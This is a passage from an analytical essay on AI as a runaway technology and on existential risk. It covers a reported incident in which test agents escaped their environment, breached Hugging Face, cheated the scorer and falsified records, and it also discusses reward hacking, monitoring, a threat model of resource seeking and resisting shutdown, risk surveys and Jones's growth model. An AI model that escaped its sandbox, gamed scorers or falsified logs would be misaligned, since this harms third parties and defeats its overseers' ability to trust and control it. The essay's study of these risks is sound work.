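OpenAI names cheating as a main cause, saying the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. In METR's slightly different account of the attack, many agents had already obtained the hidden data through a shortcut. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers not obtained by the intended method, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents would have passed without the attack, using the answers they already had.

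Some agents described the attack as unauthorized in their reasoning but joined it anyway. One held back at first, then resumed after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Because the agents' behavior varied, attributing a single motive to the whole group would be misleading.

The investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although they thought these agents were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report,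 but METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, none hid anything important to its conclusions.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google testified under oath at a New York City Council hearing that its agents had escaped test environments and reached the internet three times. The article, from a minor news site, is weaker evidence than the companies' own reports.

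### One source or two?

The strong reading of the second premise is that benefits and dangers come from the same capability. The first evidence for it here is the agents' persistence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on hopeless tasks, some tried increasingly risky methods.

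An open problem in mathematics looks much like an impossible task to the system working on it, because nobody knows in advance whether it can be solved and earlier attempts have failed. A system that stopped whenever a task looked impossible would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Initiative is useful too. Anthropic wanted its agents to look beyond the features that a normal database search would specify, and one of them found the enzyme by doing so. An agent that can understand unfamiliar software can use that ability to repair a program or break into it.

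Training also connects the two. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. If the model gets the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, training reinforces that behavior too. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test.

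Mathematics also suggests how a model's persistence might be useful without being dangerous. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a persistent model gains nothing by trying to fool the checker and can put its effort into the problem. The danger comes when a persistent model has a scorer it might fool and a network it can reach. But most useful work has no checker as strict as Lean, and an agent often needs network access to do it.

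OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for the public version of ChatGPT. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. These results count against the strong reading only if the models remain as useful under the same conditions. The property that made CFCs useful also made them harmful. An AI agent's skill can likewise be used for good or harm, but developers may be able to train away its readiness to exceed a task's limits.

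### Faulty tests and weak security

Much of the evidence supports a more reassuring explanation, that the tests were badly set up and the computers poorly protected. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

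In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorized messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Security outside OpenAI was also weak. The agents used Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online. Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, as saying that a customer had left a service open for anyone to run code on, and that the agents had used it.

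The agents also were not trying to do damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

This explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. Most people given an impossible assignment would not break into the building opposite, even if they found their office door open. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped it by combining previously unknown flaws, so carelessness only partly explains the security failure. In early July the company removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

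Both explanations can be true, but they call for different work. If weak security is the main problem, companies can reduce the risk by adding layers of protection, such as the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI has since introduced. If the models' behaviour is the main problem, each layer has to hold against systems that are getting better at finding flaws, and developers also need to change what the models try to do. OpenAI worked on both problems and paused some of its training while it did so.

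### How fast the systems improve

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50 percent time horizon, an estimate of the length of software task that a model succeeds at 50 percent of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" after testing it in March.

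A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and real jobs are messier than tests, so the figure does not mean it can replace a person for two working days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models reliably. In March it corrected a problem in its method that had raised recent models' estimated horizons by up to a quarter.

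The estimated doubling time depends on the period chosen. *Time Horizon 1.1* found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. If the trend continues for a year, a doubling time of 196 days would make the horizon about 3.6 times as long, four months would make it 8 times as long, and 89 days would make it 17 times as long.

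The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, at 14 to 16 points a year. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of anything outside it, so a steady rise in the score does not imply that what people can do with the models is growing steadily too.

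Forecasters have also been surprised. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given only a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year.

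The July incident is better evidence than either index on whether AI is advancing faster than the study of its effects. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. The activity began on 8 July, and OpenAI did not notice it until 19 July. Wiener's fear that criticism of a fast machine would arrive too late describes those eleven days quite well. The independent report came out five weeks after OpenAI noticed the activity, and by then the companies were already training more capable models.

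### Does AI speed up its own development?

None of these trends shows that AI is a runaway technology in the first sense, one that speeds up its own progress. More money, more computing power and better ideas from people could produce the same curves. If AI were increasingly accelerating its own development, one might expect the Epoch index to bend upwards. It bent upwards once, around 2024, and has been close to a straight line since, although its scale could hide an acceleration.

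The companies' internal figures are more suggestive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These ratings deserve some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

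Even so, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A simple calculation shows why the two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI takes over a share *s* of the time that research requires and does that part instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.26, the factor is about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the time. The share of work that Claude leads is not the same as the share of time removed, so the real factor could differ. It could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower because Claude takes time to work and people have to check the results. Experiments also need computing time, which faster coding does not shorten. The gap between coding activity and software releases probably has a similar cause.

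There is little independent evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and the study's main model was a few months old by the time of the Riemann proof. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, with people setting the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

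The Riemann proof has intensified the disagreement. Understanding AI notes that the mathematics needed to improve AI models resembles the work that produced the proof, so faster progress could follow within months. But skill at abstract problems may not carry over to choosing which experiments are worth running, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues may have fallen short there. Anthropic could also report a sustained doubling of pace only after it had been under way for a while, because a few good months could be luck.

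## When a side effect would be an existential catastrophe

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could investigate, strengthen its security and change how it trained its models. People deal with most side effects, including those of medicines, by correcting them after they appear. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that this would not work for the worst dangers of AI. They think the benefits could justify the risk of extinction only if that risk were negligible, because "extinction is forever" and the danger is global. Weighing a new drug against its side effects is therefore a poor model for deciding whether to accept that risk.

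### What people can do when a drug goes wrong

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients taking a placebo. Three years later Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the claims of injured patients and their families. Vioxx did great harm, but doctors could detect the problem and stop prescribing it, and some victims received money.

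None of this would be possible after human extinction. The trial needed a placebo group, but a disaster that reaches everyone leaves no unaffected group for comparison. No regulator would be left to learn from the failure, and there would be nobody to compensate. If people survived an existential catastrophe, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny, they might understand the mistake but could not undo it. Patients agree to take a drug in the hope of getting better themselves, while the risk from AI falls on 8.3 billion people, most of whom have no say in it.

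Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. About 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate, as many people are born in a little over 60 years as are alive today. If future people count as much as living ones, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of the loss. Some philosophers reject this because they think never being born wrongs nobody. On their view, extinction is about as bad as the deaths of 8.3 billion people, which is still far worse than any drug's side effects.

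The comparison works better for AI's lesser harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer can correct it and pay damages. Developers could learn enough from many such failures to avoid a fatal one if it resembled the earlier ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system might appear to be under control when it isn't, in which case its good behaviour would reassure developers until they could no longer stop it. Some of the agents in the July break-in had already tried to falsify their own records.

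### Extinction as a by-product

The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, died out in the early 1940s as the city spread over its habitat. The builders had nothing against the butterfly and simply wanted the land. Many researchers fear that people could die out in a similar way:

1. Developers cannot specify everything they want, so they train an AI system on something they can measure, such as a test score.
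2. The system ends up pursuing a goal that differs from the one they intended. This is called misalignment.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, computers and money, and harder to achieve after being switched off. The system therefore seeks resources and resists shutdown, even if nobody trained it to do either.
4. If it is far more capable than people, it may take the land, electricity and materials they need to live, or kill them because they are in its way.

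Extinction would then be a side effect in the strict sense, because nobody using the technology intended it. That would be true even if the AI system killed people deliberately.

Developers have already seen the first two steps in models that learn to cheat on tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the July break-in as an example of AI making dangerous or illegal decisions while pursuing a goal people set. There is less evidence for the third step, although the same agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The fourth step is speculation about systems that do not exist yet.

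Experts disagree about whether such a system could kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. He thinks a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus requires the right ingredients, temperature and order of steps, so the attempt would probably fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction.

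Xing's objection is strong against today's systems but weaker against a system better at biology than any biologist. Khlaaf is right about the prediction as a whole, but researchers can test some of its steps separately, for example by checking whether models resist shutdown or give useful help with laboratory work. As with mirror bacteria, researchers have no safe way to test the last step.

### The accumulative route

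The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

Suppose that AI-generated falsehoods leave people unable to agree on which news or officials to trust, while banks and power companies come to depend on AI systems that few of their employees understand. A cyberattack that a country would once have recovered from in weeks might then cause a permanent collapse. In Baum's double catastrophe, similarly, a second disaster strikes people whom the first has weakened. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a variant with no dramatic event, in which people hand over more and more tasks to AI, lose the skills to do them, and eventually cannot switch the systems off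 without losing services they need to live.

But small harms do not always add up. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coffee cup, which survives any number of small tremors but breaks in one large earthquake. Likewise, a society that recovers fully from each shock does not accumulate damage. The accumulative route therefore requires damage that lasts, or shocks that come faster than people can recover. Rapid progress in AI makes such frequent shocks more plausible.

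A gradual decline would give people more chances to notice the problem and change course, and countries that used AI less might serve as a comparison group. But it would also be easier to deny, as the damage from leaded petrol was. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics, so a gradual decline seems more likely to end in a global catastrophe than an existential one.

### Precaution against ruin

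Taleb and colleagues distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money cannot keep playing to win it back. They argue that when an action might cause ruin on a global scale, nobody should take it, however large the benefits, until its supporters have shown with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this version of the precautionary principle only to global, irreversible harm.

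The first of their three main reasons is that small risks add up, as they do at a constant hazard rate. If an action has one chance in 10,000 of causing ruin, repeating it 10,000 times brings the total chance to 63 percent. Each risk may look reasonable by itself, but a policy of accepting such risks leads almost surely to ruin. AI companies would be following such a policy if every new frontier model carried a small chance of catastrophe.

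Their second reason is that ruin lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite. Even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit, which makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis useless. Finally, they argue that doubts about scientific models call for more caution, because unpredicted outcomes are more likely when a model is less reliable.

The first argument assumes that the risk does not shrink fast enough to keep the total low. If people learned from each repetition and halved the risk every time, the total risk of a series starting at one in 10,000 would never exceed two in 10,000. So repeated risks can be tolerable if understanding improves quickly, but part of the case for calling AI a runaway technology is that understanding lags behind.

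The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made the best-known objection to strong forms of the principle more than a decade earlier. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he wrote that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates risks, including the choice to do nothing. A society that gives up advanced AI may forgo cures for diseases, and may remain exposed to a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent. But in *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein also accepted that paying to avoid a small chance of complete disaster can make sense, much like buying insurance.

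The narrower principle of Taleb and colleagues avoids part of this objection. An uncured disease is a terrible but limited harm, so it does not count as ruin. They also treat it as practically impossible for nature to end all life, since life has survived natural threats for about three billion years. There is no such record for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If AI would reduce those dangers, both building it and not building it carry some risk of ruin, and calling the harm infinite does not help anyone choose. The sensible rule would be to take the option with the lower total risk of ruin. That requires comparing probabilities, as Baum did when he weighed a 50 percent chance of survival against 40 percent.

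The principle also depends heavily on which technologies count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues left nuclear power to ordinary risk management, at least on a small scale, because its accidents are mostly local and well studied. But they wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread through ecosystems and the food supply. People have eaten these crops for about thirty years without any known catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues rejected this kind of evidence because the absence of ruin so far does not rule it out later. They are right about the logic, but it means almost no amount of good experience could persuade them to reclassify the crops.

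Hendrycks and colleagues take a more flexible position. They propose developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example less than 0.001 percent per century. With 8.3 billion people, that limit allows up to 83,000 expected deaths a century. It is about 100 million times looser than the limit Kent derived from British rules on nuclear waste.

It would still be very hard to show that AI meets the 0.001 percent target. Suppose a safety argument has one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is flawed. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, the risk from such a flaw alone is 0.001 percent, which is all the target allows. In practice, the target would rule out superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work) until safety arguments become much more reliable.

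### Estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 percent replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. They asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of this question, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the figures from the previous survey, in 2023.

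The September results came out amid a series of warnings from people who work in AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on the alignment of Anthropic's models, supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn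 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of today's methods.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute that produced lower figures. The tournament included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events.

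| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | About 0.4% |
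| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction | About 50% |

These outcomes differ in severity. The AI Impacts question includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and it sets no deadline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes even milder outcomes. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of more than $100 billion, which some hurricanes have exceeded, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

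All of these numbers are weak evidence. Weather forecasters learn whether it rained and can adjust their forecasts, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Hinton himself said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Expertise in building AI may also not help much in forecasting its effects on the world.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys, along with bias in who takes part.

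Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer. In an online discussion of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. If the same were true of the newer survey, about 26 percent of those invited, rather than 51 percent, would put the risk at 10 percent or more. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers at frontier companies publish less and were probably underrepresented.

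The laboratory interviews are even less representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and many were members of safety teams, who may have chosen that work because they were already worried. Some critics suspect that frightening statements are marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But Coxon resigned, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote a former employer.

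The estimates are not independent either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and attributes their answers partly to published polls in the training data. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating them.

We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, but they do show that many people who understand the technology do not consider it negligible. If the latest median is a hundred times too high, the risk is 0.1 percent, which still means 8.3 million expected deaths. The risk could be even lower, but nobody has an argument that superintelligence is safe comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence that colliders are.

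Researchers who accept the risk also disagree about what to do. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower.

### How much future there is to lose

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled for every year of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humanity could lose all of them if it goes extinct. Both arguments depend on the assumption that humanity would otherwise have an enormous future.

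The philosopher David Thorstad questioned this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5, a gain of half a century. If *r* is 2 percent, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk also adds half a century. Even removing the risk completely for a century adds only one century's value. If the risk stays high, there is little future to save, which counts against the astronomical value that people who think extinction is very likely often place on preventing it.

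The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. Suppose it is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. The future is then worth 800 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 100. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Some people expect a well-aligned superintelligence to lower the risk by protecting humanity from other dangers, but this assumes that humanity survives building one. The model also leaves out growth. If later centuries are better or more populous than this one, saving them is worth more.

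The argument weakens the claim that extinction risk matters more than everything else combined. But it doesn't make the deaths of 8.3 billion living people any less bad, and preventing them would be reason enough to take a 10 percent risk very seriously.

### Extinction and present harms

Other critics think discussing existential catastrophe does damage. AI systems already discriminate against job applicants, help governments watch their citizens and spread false information. These critics argue that attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that concern about a hypothetical disaster takes these away from people AI already harms. Talk of godlike machines may also flatter AI companies and make a biased hiring program seem trivial.

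Some survey results support their priorities. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can consistently consider existential risk serious and worry more about something else.

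Hendrycks and colleagues answer that society can work on several problems at once, as medicine does with different diseases. They add that the problems overlap, because mass surveillance could one day support a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. They also argue against waiting, citing an estimate that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development.

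In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The study tested public opinion, however, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose which of these risks to address.

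Some measures address both current harms and existential risk. Independent testing, incident reporting and legal liability could protect job applicants now and also expose dangerous behaviour in more capable systems. Other measures do not address both. A ban on biased hiring software would do little to stop a superintelligence, and applicants rejected by existing software would gain little from a cap on the computing power used to train frontier models.

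## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction

Taleb and colleagues would not trade any benefit for a risk of ruin, and Hendrycks and colleagues would accept only a negligible risk. Neither position depends much on how large the benefits are. Economists usually compare benefits and risks on a common scale, as governments do when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, did this for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). An economics journal published the final version in 2024.

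### The simple model

Imagine that people can switch an advanced AI on and off. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast, but each year also brings a small chance that everyone dies. The only decision is how many years to leave it running. The model uses five symbols:

- *c*₀ is consumption today, meaning what an average person buys and uses in a year.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption while the AI runs.
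- *d* is the yearly risk of extinction while the AI runs, a constant hazard rate.
- *T* is the number of years the AI runs.
- *u*(*c*) is utility, or how good a year of life is for someone who consumes *c*. Being dead counts as zero.

After *T* years consumption has risen to *c* = *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that any survivors consume *c* for ever after. The aim is to choose the *T* that makes

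exp(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*))

as large as possible.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. With probability *d* everyone loses a life worth *u*(*c*) a year. If they survive, consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit is worth *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility of consumption. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

*d* × *u*(*c*) < *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*).

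Dividing both sides by *d* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/*d*.

The left side, which Jones calls *v*(*c*), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and another year of life is worth more. The best policy is therefore to run the AI until *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*d* and then switch it off.

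US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so *v* starts at 6. AI that brings growth of 10 percent a year is worth switching on only if the extinction risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

### How much depends on risk aversion

The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Someone with this coefficient would stake half their income on a coin toss if winning would more than double that income. Someone with a coefficient of 2 would refuse the bet however large the prize.

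If *g* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today's consumption is set at 1 for convenience.

With logarithmic utility, *v*(*c*) = 6 + log *c*. This reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, meaning consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is 33 percent.

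With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise of only 57 percent. The AI runs for four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at *d* = 1% | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk | Years of use at *d* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
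| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

A one-in-three risk of killing everyone is startling, but so is the size of the reward. For comparison, US output per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870.

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/*d* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on. At 1.5 percent, someone with logarithmic utility would run it for just under seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. A small change in *d* can therefore reduce the time the AI should run from decades to zero, and nobody knows what *d* is. Jones calls his values for it "completely made up", and he chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

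### Why infinite wealth is a limited gain

With risk aversion of 2, a year of life today has a utility of 7 − 1, or 6. As consumption rises, 1/*c* shrinks towards zero and utility approaches 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now.

Some writers expect AI to bring a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. Suppose that AI brought infinite consumption immediately, but with a one-time risk *p* of extinction. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the gamble is worth taking when its expected utility, (1 − *p*) × 7, is more than 6, the utility of today's consumption. This means *p* must be below 1/7, or about 14 percent. But people in rich countries would get richer even without advanced AI, and when Jones allows for ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to 7 percent.

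Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer values above 1 anyway. But the limit of 7 is open to challenge because it assumes that money can buy only small improvements to an already comfortable life. An AI that cured chronic pain or depression might improve a year of life by more than a sixth.

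### Longer lives

The second half of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds the possibility that AI will help people live longer. The choice is now between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

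| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At risk aversion of 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than infinite wealth. A calculation that leaves out consumption shows why. In the model, future years lose 1 percent of their weight a year because people may not live to see them, and another 1 percent because of discounting, the practice of giving later years less weight. A steady stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of extinction would reduce the 67 years to 50 again, so the longer lives alone justify a risk of up to about 25 percent.

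By the same calculation, cutting mortality by a tenth would justify a 5 percent risk of extinction, about the same risk that raising growth from 2 to 10 percent forever would justify. Lower mortality adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so the two effects are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) wrote, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Extra consumption adds less pleasure the more people already have, as a fourth television adds less than a third, but an extra year of life does not lose value in this way.

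Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would object that a death from cancer leaves everybody else alive, and Jones acknowledges that those who consider extinction worse would want lower limits.

In Jones's model, more concern for future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on how AI affects health. Future people enter the model only through the number of people and the discount rate. Both drop out of the simple version, because future people share the gains as well as the risk. In the richer version with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not reduce mortality. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent,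 because later generations would live longer too.

Part of that rise comes from population growth, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling lifespans justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent if nobody discounts the future. The population still ends up twice as large, so someone who doesn't value a larger population has reason to reject the figure as a guide for society.

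In these results, whether the risk from AI is justified depends on how much AI reduces mortality. With risk aversion of 2, 10 percent growth alone would justify a risk of about 5 percent, while growth and halved mortality together would justify about 30 percent. The median estimate of the risk in the latest AI Impacts survey is 10 percent. So far there is little evidence that AI can halve mortality. Medicine might also do so eventually without AI, in which case AI would only bring the gain sooner.

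### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. According to Gilson (2026), Jones has both misuse and side effects in mind. The model combines them into a single probability.

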